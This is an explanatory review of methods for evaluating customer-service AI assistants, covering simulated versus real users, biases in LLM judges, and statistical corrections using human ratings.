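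Some of this error would appear even with a perfect simulator. If an assistant's true success rate on a task is 20%, it will fail all five runs about a third of the time. So the tasks in the 0% group are probably a little easier than they look, and those in the 100% group a little harder. Each level also has only three tasks, so one unusual task can change the result considerably. Zhou and colleagues reduced this problem by averaging each task's difficulty over all their simulators.

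The differences between groups of people are more convincing because they don't depend on how the researchers sorted the tasks. The next table compares White participants who mostly spoke Standard American English (SAE) with Black participants who mostly spoke African American Vernacular English (AAVE).

| Age | Success, SAE | Success, AAVE | Calibration error, SAE | Calibration error, AAVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
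| 18–34 | 49.2% | 41.0% | 13.0 | 18.9 |
| 35–54 | 52.2% | 39.9% | 11.3 | 21.6 |
| 55 and over | 52.1% | 33.4% | 14.5 | 20.5 |
| All | 50.6% | 39.4% | 11.7 | 20.3 |

The simulated average of 50% was almost exactly right for SAE speakers and more than ten points too high for AAVE speakers. The gap in success between the groups remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The gap was widest among the oldest participants, but its exact size at that age is uncertain because the oldest AAVE group had only 22 people.

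The study can't show that dialect itself caused the gap, because the two groups also differed in race and perhaps in other ways. The assistant more often took the right action with the wrong details, such as the wrong item, when talking with AAVE speakers. This happened in 39.0% of their conversations, compared with 25.2% of those with SAE speakers.

Success rates among young participants in India, Kenya and Nigeria were between 43.5% and 46.2%, and the differences between countries were not statistically significant. Calibration errors for these three groups ranged from 15.6 to 18.9, all higher than for young SAE speakers.

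Small changes to the simulator's prompt reduced the calibration error for some groups and increased it for others. Simulated customers used polite words in 39.2% of their messages, compared with 19.9% for people, so Seshadri and colleagues told the simulator to be polite less often. The error fell by 4.9 points for AAVE speakers but rose by 2.4 for SAE speakers. Giving the simulator a local name and city reduced the error by 7.9 points for India and increased it by 8.6 for Kenya. These figures are probably noisy, since the politeness instruction alone moved 11 of the 18 tasks to a different level of difficulty.

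### Difficult customers or careless role-players?

Zhou and colleagues argue that success rates were higher with simulators because simulated customers are too easy to serve. But participants may also have made mistakes that a real customer would not. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators to find out who was responsible for the failures.

| Responsible for the failure | People | Simulators |
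|---|---|---|
| Customer | 62.2% | 40.0% |
| Assistant | 24.5% | 48.9% |
| Both | 11.1% | 2.2% |
| Other | 2.2% | 8.9% |

Real customers misunderstand things too, and a good assistant should catch some of their mistakes. But other mistakes happen because participants are playing a role. For example, a participant can easily overlook a line in a brief that asks for the most expensive skateboard, while someone who actually wants that skateboard is unlikely to forget it. If the participant misses the line, τ-bench's strict check marks the run as failed.

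*UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026), a study without human participants, also casts some doubt on the "easy mode" explanation. It tested seven simulators on 375 tasks from newer versions of τ-bench, with GPT-5.5 as the assistant, and used a language model to check whether each simulator had followed its brief. The most common fault was giving information before the assistant asked for it. If this made tasks easier, success should have been higher in those runs, but it was 4.3 points lower on average. When the simulator strayed from its goal, success fell by 51.5 points.

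In successful runs, the assistant made about one fewer tool call when the customer volunteered information. An assistant tested this way gets less practice at asking for what it needs, even if its score barely changes. These comparisons between runs are observational, and simulators may volunteer more on harder tasks. Still, the comparisons suggest that how reliably a customer follows the brief affects success more than how soon the customer shares the details.

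It is therefore unclear how much of the difference between 63.6% and 77.8% would remain with customers who had a real need. The difference could even grow, since in the study of Pittsburgh's bus information line, real callers completed fewer tasks than recruited participants.

Faulty tasks add to the uncertainty. *J-tau* (2026), which presents a Japanese version of the benchmark, reports that even revised versions of τ-bench contain tasks that are impossible or have no single correct outcome. The agent fails an impossible task with every customer, real or simulated, so such tasks make the gap look smaller. Tasks with several reasonable outcomes could make the gap look larger if people choose an unexpected outcome more often than simulators do.

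### Do newer simulators come closer?

Most of the models in these studies are now old. Seshadri and colleagues' assistant, GPT-4o, dates from May 2024. *CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) is the closest thing to a repeat with newer models. It reused 483 of Zhou and colleagues' human conversations, in which the assistant had succeeded 61% of the time, and ran new simulators against the same assistant model. With no added persona, the success rate was off by 9 percentage points when GPT-5.4 Mini played the customer and by 21 when Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite did. The paper reports only the size of these errors, so we can't tell whether the simulators made the test too easy or too hard. Several methods for adding a persona made the errors larger.

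A simulator can get the average nearly right and still predict individual conversations poorly. Kantharuban and Mueller also checked whether the assistant succeeded with the simulator in the same cases as with the matching person. Both simulators scored 0.56 on a measure where 1 is perfect and random guessing gives about 0.5. A perfect score is not a realistic target, because two people with the same brief would not always get the same result either. But these simulators were of little use for predicting which customers the assistant would fail.

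Results also depend heavily on the choice of simulator. In Jain and Sandhu's study, replacing only the simulated customer raised GPT-5.5's average score from 64.4% to 79.6%. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a report on training an open model, describes a larger shift for GLM-4.5-Air, which scored 57.0% on shop tasks with Claude Sonnet 4 as the customer and 80.7% with Claude Sonnet 5. The Sonnet 5 customer produced the highest scores in all twelve combinations of assistant and subject area. Neither study used real people, so there is no way to tell whether the higher or lower scores were closer to the truth.

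The ranking of assistants was more stable in the *Rufus-Air* tests, and on telephone-support tasks all three simulators produced the same order. This is encouraging for developers who only need to choose between assistants, but simulators could all favour an assistant that people like less.

The two human studies cannot settle this, because the participants in each used only one assistant. Zhou and colleagues repeated part of their comparison with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the assistant. The index ranked the five simulators they tried in almost the same order as before, but no people talked to that assistant. Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing many assistants with simulators first, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds.

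## Why do LLM judges rate conversations differently from people?

A language model may score the conversation even when a real person plays the customer, and its scores can differ from people's for several reasons. Some differences are easy to correct, such as when the judge scores every assistant too high. Others mean that the judge's scores don't separate good conversations from bad ones.

### The judge was not in the conversation

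Like a human reader, a judge sees only the finished transcript, without the effort or annoyance of the conversation itself.

*Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (Züfle, Schmidtová et al., 2026) tested four models on CANDOR, a collection of 1,656 recorded conversations in which strangers talked for at least 25 minutes. Each conversation has a success score from 0 to 1, based on surveys the participants completed afterwards. The best judge's scores had a Spearman correlation of only 0.32 with these success scores. Using audio instead of transcripts raised the correlation from 0.21 to 0.32 for Phi-4, but lowered it from 0.24 to 0.09 for Qwen2.5-Omni. These conversations were all between people, but *Evaluating Speech-to-Text x LLM x Text-to-Speech Combinations for AI Interview Systems* (2025) also reports consistently weak correlations between an LLM judge's scores and the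 ratings of candidates interviewed by an AI. Not all candidates gave feedback, so their ratings may over-represent very good and very bad experiences.

LLM judges can agree much more closely with people who only read the conversation. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) had three people rate satisfaction in 150 customer-service conversations between assistants and simulated customers. The correlation with these ratings was 0.846 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.827 for GPT-5.5, about the same as the 0.85 between people. These results aren't directly comparable with those from CANDOR, because *GAUGE* used much stronger models and a different kind of conversation, but they are consistent with the gap between readers and users in the human studies.

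Giving the judge information about the user may not be enough to close this gap. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) tested this outside dialogue, with a tool that writes personalised research reports. Four LLM judges received material about each user, including papers and earlier actions, and predicted whether that user would like an output. They did no better than always guessing the more common answer.

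### Errors of level and errors of discrimination

Suppose people rate four conversations 1, 2, 4 and 5, and two hypothetical judges score them too.

| | People | Judge C | Judge D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 3, 3.5, 4.5, 5 | 4, 5, 5, 4 |
| Average score | 3 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Correlation with people | – | 1.0 | 0 |
| Scores after the best linear correction | – | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 3, 3, 3, 3 |

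Judge C makes an error of level. It scores conversations too high, especially bad ones, but doubling its scores and subtracting 5 gives exactly the human ratings. Judge D makes an error of discrimination because it gives the best and the worst conversation the same score. The linear correction with the smallest squared error for its scores gives every conversation a 3.

In practice, LLM judges usually make both errors, and stretching and shifting their scores can remove only the first. Züfle and colleagues' correction put different judges' scores on a common scale but didn't make any judge better at picking the more successful conversation.

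Whether a bias affects only the level also depends on whom it favours. An extra point for just one assistant can change the ranking.

### Different uses of the scale

The simplest differences come from consistent biases, such as leniency. In early trials for *ChatChecker*, a tool for testing dialogue systems, Mayr, Schimpf and Bohné (2025) found that GPT-4o rated conversations too highly, and they changed the prompt to counter this. In *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a test of how well models follow long conversations, one of three judges was 3 to 4 percentage points more lenient than the others. The judges still ranked the tested models almost identically, with correlations of at least 0.98, so the leniency mostly affected the level of the scores.

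People and LLM judges also differ in how often they call a tie. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, people rated 22% of comparisons as ties, while GPT-5-mini rated 7.4% as ties and Gemma 4 rated 0.6%. This accounts for much of the disagreement. When the two judges picked the same conversation and ties were left out, people agreed with them 83.2% of the time. Both human annotators agreed with each other against a judge in fewer than 5% of the pairs.

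A difference between judges may be more than a harmless shift in scores. *Enjoy Your Talk* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used one model to judge conversations between assistants and simulated users, then rescored a small sample with another model. The average scores for empathy and two similar qualities fell by 0.55 to 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 5. The paper describes this as a general shift that preserves the ranking of assistants.

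The results for individual assistants are less reassuring. On a 100-point scale, the change in empathy scores ranged from a drop of 61 points to a rise of 31. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, tested on the same set of simulated users, scored 73.4 and 70.7 for empathy under the first judge. In the sample, the new judge lowered their scores by 61 and 17 points. If those changes held for all the conversations, the order would reverse, with scores of about 12 and 54. The sample has only about four conversations per assistant, so the changes may be largely chance. Even so, it can't show that one correction would work for every assistant, and there were no human ratings to show which judge was closer to people.

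### Does the rating scale matter?

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLM judges agree more closely with people on a scale of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 or 0 to 100. Twelve graduate students and six LLM judges rated the same 150 items on all three scales and could use fractions. The items came from six benchmarks, of which only MT-Bench tests chatbot answers to open-ended questions. The others cover tasks such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing or whether a text is toxic.

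The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which, unlike an ordinary correlation, falls when a judge's scores are too high or too spread out. When comparing the average human score with the average judge score on n items, it is

ICC = (MSᵢ − MSₑ) / (MSᵢ + MSₑ + (2/n)(MSᵣ − MSₑ)).

Here MSᵢ measures how much the items differ, MSᵣ measures how much the average scores of the two sets differ, and MSₑ is the remaining disagreement. Judge C's scores correlate perfectly with people's, but its ICC is only 0.67, which its correction would raise to 1.

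| Scale | ICC, all items | ICC, MT-Bench only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.853 | 0.517 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.805 | 0.570 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.840 | 0.470 |

Overall, agreement was highest on the 0–5 scale, but on MT-Bench it was highest on the 0–10 scale. MT-Bench contributed only 25 items, so the experiment doesn't establish which scale is best for conversations.

Changing the rating scale affects more than the overall level of a judge's scores. If a judge only stretched the same opinions over a longer scale, its scores would match almost perfectly once converted back. The average intraclass correlation (ICC) between a judge's own scores on the three scales was 0.958 for moral choices but only 0.740 for MT-Bench, where the small model Mistral 7B had an ICC of 0.479. So a score out of 10 isn't necessarily twice what the same judge would have given out of 5.

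### Position and length

Many of the known biases in LLM judges were documented in 2023 and 2024. Li and colleagues cite earlier findings that judges favoured longer answers, options later in a list and text from the same model as the judge. We can use these findings to decide which biases to check for, but not to estimate how large they are in a current judge.

In 2026, Züfle and colleagues found a severe position bias in the opposite direction, though in small models. When Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-Omni had to choose between two CANDOR conversations, they picked the first about 90% of the time. Showing every pair in both orders reveals this bias, and averaging the two answers cancels a constant preference for one position. But if a judge always picks the first conversation, averaging leaves every pair tied, so the results can't show which conversation is better.

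A preference for length is harder to identify, because length can be a real sign of quality. In CANDOR, the longer conversation was the more successful one in 83.2% of pairs that compared the most and least successful conversations, probably because strangers who enjoy talking do it for longer.

The opposite held for customer service. Züfle and colleagues also collected 200 calls in which people booked or changed a flight with one of four AI systems or a human agent. Human raters compared the calls in pairs. Always choosing the shorter call matched their verdict on which agent had handled the task better 65.0% of the time, while individual raters agreed with the others 84.2% of the time. Most of the LLM judges did no better than this rule. One version of Qwen3-Omni agreed with the raters only 38.4% of the time, close to the 35% that a judge would get by always choosing the longer call. A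 preference for longer calls would produce this result, but the researchers didn't test that explanation.

### Do judges favour their own family?

Self-preference, where a judge gives higher scores to outputs from itself or from related models, has the most contradictory evidence.

Dou and colleagues found no sign that the five models they tested as raters for SimulatorArena favoured their own output. GPT-4o gave its own maths tutoring the highest score, but three of the other models also rated GPT-4o highest, which suggests that it really was the best tutor. *DialogueForge* (2025) used a similar check on simulated conversations and found that GPT-4o's also scored well when Claude 3.7 was the judge. *Hy-MultiTurn* adjusted for each judge's leniency and each model's ability, and found that judges favoured models from their own family by only 0.4 percentage points, which could be due to chance.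 But Bodhwani and colleagues report a same-family advantage of 0.75 points on a seven-point scale in customer service.

Earlier studies may have overstated how much LLM judges favour their own answers. A model that writes better answers than its rivals should prefer its own. A judge will also make mistakes on questions it finds difficult, and some of those mistakes will favour its own answer by chance. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) repeated four influential studies and attributes an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference to such mistakes. Half of the experiments that had reported self-preference lost statistical significance, so the evidence for bias is much weaker but hasn't disappeared.

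The kind of score may explain some of the remaining conflict. *Hy-MultiTurn* asks judges for many decisions about specific items, and the judges agreed on 94.1% of them. Bodhwani and colleagues used broader scores, which leave more room for a judge's taste in style. If several LLM judges all like a style that people dislike, they will still agree with one another, and only human ratings can reveal the difference.

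### Long conversations

Models can overlook information in the middle of a long text, a problem called "lost in the middle". *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (2025) cites earlier work that found LLM judges performed significantly worse on very long conversations.

CANDOR is a more direct example, because Züfle and colleagues asked the same models to score conversations one at a time and to compare them in pairs. Each pair had one of the 91 most successful conversations and one of the 35 least successful.

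| Judge, reading transcripts | Correct choices from separate scores | Correct choices from reading both |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 94.3% | 55.0% |
| Phi-4 | 73.4% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 71.4% | 80.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 90.3% | 91.0% |

Qwen2.5-Omni could distinguish these conversations when given them separately, but performed close to chance when given both together. The two largest models did not have this problem. The effects of length and position bias are hard to separate here, because a model that can't keep track of two long transcripts might default to the first. Length also doesn't explain every failure, since the judges did poorly on the flight calls too, which averaged only about five minutes.

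### Vague and mismatched criteria

LLM judges agree with people less when the criterion is subjective. In Li and colleagues' experiment on a 0–5 scale, the ICC between people and judges was 0.905 for sentence similarity and 0.517 for MT-Bench. The human panel's own reliability on MT-Bench was still 0.899, so people largely shared a standard even though the criterion was subjective. The LLM panel's reliability was only 0.632, which means the models applied the criterion less consistently than people did.

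Sometimes a judge follows its criterion well, but the criterion measures the wrong thing. Bodhwani and colleagues checked whether the customers' tasks had succeeded. Of the conversations that the human panel rated as satisfying, 57.5% had failed, almost the same as the 57.3% failure rate in the whole sample. A judge that reproduced these satisfaction ratings perfectly would therefore give almost no information about whether a task succeeded. τ-bench's database check and participants' ratings show a similar mismatch.

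The researchers then gave judges two sets of instructions for a larger collection of conversations. Under the first, judges rated how satisfied a shopper would feel, without seeing the task or the assistant's tool calls. Under the second, they saw both and assessed whether the assistant had followed the company's policy and solved the problem. When one successful and one failed conversation were picked at random, judges scored the successful one higher 49% of the time under the first set (counting ties as half), no better than guessing, and 73% of the time under the second. Because the instructions and the information changed together, the study doesn't show which mattered more.

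A narrow range of human ratings can also make agreement look worse than it is. *ES-MemEval* (2026) compared an LLM judge with people on two versions of an emotional-support assistant. For one version, the judge and the people gave the same score 70% of the time, with a kappa of 0.57. For the other, they matched 86.7% of the time, but kappa was only 0.19, mainly because people had rated nearly all of its conversations highly.

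MT-Bench shows the same effect with a different measure. Judges had a smaller average error there than on the other five benchmarks, but also the lowest ICC. If most answers deserve about a 4, a judge can give each one close to the right score without distinguishing better answers from worse ones.

### Why studies disagree about whether judges work

Mayr and colleagues used the same GPT-4o rater on two types of conversation. On 125 open-ended chats, its overall ratings correlated at 0.683 with the average human rating. On three sets of 100 task-oriented conversations, such as booking a hotel, the correlations ranged from 0.222 to 0.268.

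One explanation is that an LLM judge can assess the quality of a chat from its text but may not be able to tell that a polite booking has the wrong date. This can't be the whole explanation, because the human ratings of the bookings came from annotators who also read the conversations, not from the customers. A narrow range of ratings could also lower the correlation. Noise in the human ratings probably doesn't explain the difference by itself, since even a reliability of 0.5 would allow a correlation of about 0.71. The results don't show how much each explanation contributes.

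*Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue* (Zhang and Traum, 2026) reaches a much more positive conclusion. Two people and two LLMs rated three possible replies in each of 20 conversations where the speaker had an assigned persona. The average correlation was 0.437 between the two people and ranged from 0.290 to 0.544 across pairs of one person and one model. Zhang and Traum found no significant differences between these correlations and call the human and LLM ratings "statistically indistinguishable".

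The test used only 20 conversations, so it could easily miss a large difference. A correlation of 0.43 from a sample that small is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0 to 0.73. The models and people agreed on the easiest comparison, as both gave the original human-written replies the highest average rating. The study also tested only single replies, so it provides little evidence about judging a whole conversation.

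Dou and colleagues' results look better still, but they compared averages.

| | What people rated | What the study compared | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayr and colleagues | Open chat | Single conversations | 0.68 |
| Mayr and colleagues | Task-oriented dialogue | Single conversations | 0.22–0.27 |
| Zhang and Traum | Replies in persona-based chat | Single replies | 0.29–0.54 |
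| Züfle and colleagues | Their own conversations with strangers | Single conversations | 0.32 at best |
| Bodhwani and colleagues | Satisfaction in customer service | Single conversations, three readers each | 0.83–0.85 |
| Dou and colleagues | Their own tutoring or writing session | Averages over 27 groups | 0.83–0.89 |

Averaging ratings over many conversations can greatly increase the correlation between LLM and human ratings. Dou and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate new conversations with simulated users, and compared those ratings with the human ones. With one of their basic simulators in maths tutoring, the correlation was 0.27 for single conversations, 0.61 for the 27 groups and 0.97 for the nine assistants. How reliable the setup appears therefore depends heavily on which figure is reported. These figures also reflect differences between simulated and real users, so they don't test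 the judge alone.

Averaging helps only if the assistants really differ. For document writing, the corresponding correlations were 0.31, 0.55 and 0.22. People gave seven of the nine assistants average ratings between 8.45 and 8.82, which left little difference to rank them by.

The same problem appears when the standard is task success instead of human ratings. Claude Opus 4.8, instructed to check policy and results, ranked 25 versions of customer-service assistants almost correctly, with a correlation of 0.94. It picked the worse assistant in fewer than 1% of pairs whose success rates were far apart, but in 31% of pairs whose rates were within ten percentage points. The 31% figure is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 12% to 50%. More than half of the pairs among the better assistants were within ten points, and developers often have to choose between assistants like these.

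## How can human ratings correct an LLM judge?

A developer can use a few hundred human ratings to correct the judge's score for each conversation, or to correct its average score over thousands of conversations that people haven't rated. Correcting the average is easier because the developer only needs to know how far off the judge is overall. To correct individual scores, the developer has to know which conversations the judge gets wrong.

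### Predicting each rater's score

*LLM-Rubric* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2024) corrected a judge one conversation at a time. The judge was GPT-3.5 Turbo, now an old model, and it rated conversations in which assistants answered questions about Azure, Microsoft's cloud-computing service.

The judge answers nine questions about each conversation. Eight concern specific qualities, such as whether the assistant sounds natural, repeats itself or cites suitable sources. The ninth asks how satisfied the user would be overall, on a scale from 1 to 4. Each question goes into a separate prompt so that one answer can't influence another. The researchers record the probability of every possible answer. For overall satisfaction, the probabilities might be 5% for a 1, 15% for a 2, 60% for a 3 and 20% for a 4.

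These probabilities form a list of numbers, x, which goes into a small neural network. For rater a and question i, and leaving out constant terms, the network calculates

z₁ = σ((W₁ + W₁ᵃ) x)

z₂ = σ((W₂ + W₂ᵃ) z₁)

p̂ᵢᵃ = softmax((Vᵢ + Vᵢᵃ) z₂)

All raters share the weights W₁, W₂ and Vᵢ, while the weights marked with an a belong to one rater. σ is a nonlinear function, and softmax turns the final numbers into predicted probabilities that this rater will give each answer. The predicted rating is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by these probabilities.

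Training adjusts the network's weights to maximize the probability of the ratings people gave, first on all nine questions and then on overall satisfaction alone. The training ratings came from 24 professional annotators, who read 250 conversations with simulated users. The network was tested on first-person ratings, which 13 of the same annotators gave to 223 conversations they held themselves.

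The table gives the root mean squared error and the correlation with people's ratings. The root mean squared error counts large errors more heavily than the mean absolute error does.

| Prediction of overall satisfaction | Error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected judge | 0.901 | 0.14 |
| The same average for every conversation | 0.82 | – |
| Correction based on the satisfaction question alone | 0.784 | 0.21 |
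| LLM-Rubric without rater-specific weights | 0.601 | 0.20 |
| LLM-Rubric | 0.422 | 0.35 |
| LLM-Rubric, given the rater's own answers to the other eight questions | 0.289 | 0.72 |

The uncorrected judge did worse than a constant guess. Correcting its satisfaction score barely helped, so most of the gain came from the extra questions and the rater-specific weights. Removing the question about whether the assistant cited sources cut the correlation from 0.35 to 0.08, while removing the one about repetition made almost no difference.

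The errors and correlations are hard to reconcile. In cross-validation on the simulated conversations, LLM-Rubric had a correlation of 0.40 and an error of 0.396, compared with 0.82 for a constant guess. But predictions with a correlation of r can't have an error below √(1 − r²) times the spread of the ratings, which would be about 0.75 here. Both figures could be right if each correlation is an average of correlations calculated separately for each rater. Much of the fall in error would then come from learning which raters are strict. Knowing this helps to reproduce their ratings but not to decide which conversation was better, so the correlation of 0.35 is the safer guide to how well the corrected judge separates good conversations from bad ones.

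The last row of the table shows that people's overall satisfaction was fairly predictable from their own answers to the specific questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo often answered those questions differently, so improving the judge might help more than improving the correction.

### Modelling how judges differ from people

A neural network doesn't explain what the judge gets wrong. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, use a simpler model that does. It assumes that people's ratings reflect an underlying score for each response, Zₚ, and that the judge's underlying score is

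Zⱼ = βZₚ + γX.

X contains measurable features such as length or number of paragraphs, and γ describes how much each one shifts the judge's score relative to people's. If γ is positive for length, the judge rewards length more than people do.

Nobody can observe Zₚ directly, but Zⱼ follows from the probabilities the judge assigns to each rating. A logistic regression of the human ratings on Zⱼ and X then estimates β and γ. Rearranging the equation gives the corrected score, Zₚ = (Zⱼ − γX) / β.

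Suppose a judge gives a 90% probability that a reply is good. With only two possible ratings, Zⱼ is the log odds, ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. If β is 1 and the judge adds 0.5 for every 100 words above the average length, the correction subtracts 1 from the score of a reply 200 words longer than average, leaving 1.2. If people's cutoff between the two ratings is zero, a score of 1.2 means a 77% chance that a person would call the reply good.

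The correction removes only the part of the judge's preference that people don't share. In the CANDOR recordings, for example, longer conversations between strangers were usually more successful, so removing the entire effect of length from the judge's scores would have made them less accurate.

Maia Polo and colleagues tested the method with six judges on two collections of chatbot responses, and the corrected judges agreed better with people. The model also gives a confidence interval for each γ, so a developer can check whether an apparent bias could be due to chance. But the model can only adjust for features included in X. If a judge misses that a polite assistant booked the wrong date, adjusting for the number of words won't correct that mistake.

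For longer conversations, *MELISSA* (2025) divides each conversation into parts, has an LLM judge score them, and learns from human ratings how to adjust the scores. On 100 technical interviews conducted by an AI and rated by experts, this adjustment alone reduced the error by more than half. A further step, in which a model audited the scores, gave mixed results and often changed scores that were already good.

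*MELISSA* concludes that LLMs have trouble with the rating scale rather than with telling good from bad. A large drop in error after correction isn't enough to show this. Judge D from the previous section gave the best and the worst conversation the same score, yet the best linear correction halves its mean squared error, from 5 to 2.5, by giving every conversation a 3. Checking whether the corrected judge beats a constant guess, as in Hashemi and colleagues' comparison, is more informative.

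*MELISSA* also reports that a corrected GPT-4o-mini outperformed an uncorrected Claude 3.5. This is a good reason to correct a cheap judge before paying for an expensive one. But a corrected Claude 3.5 might have done even better.

### Fine-tuning and examples in the prompt

A developer can also try to change the judge itself, rather than adjust its scores afterwards, by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on human ratings. Fine-tuning could make the judge's scores reflect things that the original scores don't, which no adjustment of those scores can do. But Maia Polo and colleagues point out that fine-tuning is often impractical with few ratings, and impossible when the developer can only use the model through a provider's interface. A score correction with a few parameters can work with far less data.

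Adding a few human-rated examples to the judge's prompt takes less effort, but the results are inconsistent. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) gave four judges four examples each on five datasets, only some of which involve chatbots. They measured how often a judge matched the other annotators at least as well as a randomly chosen annotator did. The examples raised this rate in 13 of the 20 judge-dataset combinations and lowered it in five.

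The gains were by far the largest on ratings of text summaries, where the examples brought the judges' distribution of scores closer to people's. On MT-Bench conversations, the figure rose by at most one percentage point. For replies offering emotional support to queer teenagers, the examples helped Gemini 1.5 Flash but made GPT-4o worse. Hashemi and colleagues found no significant improvement from examples in a pilot experiment.

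Examples therefore seem most useful for showing a judge how people use the scale, which a statistical correction can also account for. A developer can combine the two, but should use different human ratings for each. A judge may be unusually accurate on conversations whose ratings it has already seen, so reusing them for the correction could make its errors look too small.

### Correcting a pass rate

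Many decisions depend on an average, such as the share of conversations that people would consider good. Suppose an LLM judge passes 80% of 10,000 conversations, and people rate 200 of the 10,000, chosen at random, without seeing the judge's verdicts.

| | People pass | People fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 134 | 30 | 164 |
| Judge fails | 6 | 30 | 36 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | 200 |

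In this sample, the judge passes 82% of conversations and people pass 70%, so the judge's pass rate is 12 percentage points too high. Subtracting those 12 points from the judge's 80% pass rate on all the conversations gives a corrected estimate of 68%.

This is the difference estimator. Let Y be 1 if people pass a conversation and 0 if they fail it, and let J be the judge's verdict in the same form. The average of Y is always equal to the average of J plus the average of Y − J. The large sample provides a precise estimate of the average of J, and the small sample provides an estimate of the average difference:

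estimate = J̄ (all 10,000) + Ȳ (the 200) − J̄ (the 200).

If the 200 are a random sample, the estimate is right on average however bad the judge is. It also corrects for some of the luck in drawing the sample. The judge passed 82% of these 200 but only 80% overall, which suggests that the sample was slightly better than the full set, so the estimate is 68% rather than the 70% that people passed.

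The judge's errors do affect the precision. The difference Y − J is −1 for the 15% of conversations that the judge wrongly passes, +1 for the 3% that it wrongly fails, and 0 for the rest. Its variance is therefore

0.15 + 0.03 − 0.12² = 0.166.

Dividing by 200 and taking the square root gives 0.029, a standard error of 2.9 percentage points. The 10,000 verdicts have a standard error of only 0.4 points, which hardly changes the total. Human ratings alone would have a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or 3.2 points.

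The gain in precision is small. About 250 human ratings without any judge would have been just as precise, so the 10,000 verdicts add only as much precision as about 50 more human ratings. The correction helps mainly by removing the bias. Without the correction, the usual 95% interval would run from about 79% to 81%, which looks very precise but is far from 68%.

The judge and people disagree on only 18% of conversations, but the judge passes 30 of the 60 conversations that people fail, a false-positive rate of 50%. If a judge had the same 12-point bias but disagreed with people on more than about 22% of conversations, using it would make the estimate less precise than using the human ratings alone.

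### How many human ratings are enough?

The difference estimator gives full weight to the judge even when its verdicts are noisy. A refinement multiplies them by a number λ:

estimate = Ȳ (the 200) + λ (J̄ (all 10,000) − J̄ (the 200)).

With λ = 0 the judge has no influence, and λ = 1 gives the difference estimator. When the judged sample is very large, the best λ is close to the covariance of Y and J divided by the variance of J. Here that ratio is 0.65, which gives an estimate of 68.7% with a standard error of 2.7 points.

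The best possible gain depends on the correlation r between the judge's verdicts and people's. Even with unlimited verdicts, n human ratings are equivalent to at most n / (1 − r²) ratings used without a judge. In the example, r is about 0.55, so the limit for 200 ratings is about 285. If r were only about 0.3, as for the best judge on CANDOR, the limit would be 220. If r were 0.85, about what the best judge reached on customer-service satisfaction in *GAUGE*, it would be about 720.

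von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues (2026), in *The RAT*, found a similarly small gain in an experiment outside dialogue. They tested systems that look up documents to answer a single question, and used a Bayesian model, which starts with a range of plausible success rates and narrows it as labels arrive. The model treats a judge's verdict as a noisy observation of the true label. With 200 human-labelled answers, the 95% interval for the success rate was 12.5 percentage points wide. Adding 5,000 verdicts from GPT-4o-mini narrowed it to 11.5 points and left the average error almost unchanged. About 35 more human labels would have narrowed the interval as much.

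The judge recognised most correct answers but also accepted between 32% and 43% of wrong ones, depending on the system. Some of those answers may actually have been right, because the "human" labels came from exact matching with reference answers written by people, so a correct answer in different words could count as wrong. A judge with fewer false positives would add more information, and newer models may well have fewer than GPT-4o-mini. But with any model, thousands of verdicts can't make up for a weak correlation with human judgments.

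The number of ratings needed also depends on the decision the developer is making. To estimate the pass rate in the example to within 3 percentage points, with 95% confidence, a developer would need about 760 human ratings with the difference estimator and about 900 without the judge. Comparing two assistants takes more ratings. If each has its own 200 ratings and a standard error of 2.9 points, the difference between them has a standard error of 4.1 points, so a gap of less than about 8 points could be due to chance.

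### Correcting by the judge's error rates

The difference estimator can be biased if the human sample isn't random. A developer might have people rate many bad conversations to learn how the judge handles them, which makes the judge look worse on average than it is. The developer can correct for this by giving more weight to rated conversations that were less likely to be chosen, or by using the Rogan–Gladen correction, which comes from medical testing.

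*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it from two rates. Let q₁ be the share of good conversations that the judge passes and q₀ the share of bad conversations that it fails. If the true pass rate is θ, the judge will pass

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

In the example, q₁ is 134/140, or 0.957, and q₀ is 30/60, or 0.5. With p at 0.80, the corrected pass rate is 0.30 / 0.457, or 65.6%.

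Dividing by 0.457 more than doubles any error in the other figures. The standard error in the example is about 5.5 points, much worse than the 3.2 from human ratings alone. Most of that error comes from estimating q₀ from only 60 bad conversations. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) therefore gives a method for choosing how many good and bad examples to label, and a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in both rates.

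With very few labels, the correction can produce impossible estimates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used it outside dialogue, to estimate how often models recommend films and products that aren't in a catalogue. For films, one of the judge's error rates was estimated from only three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. The labelling form also showed people the judge's verdict, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

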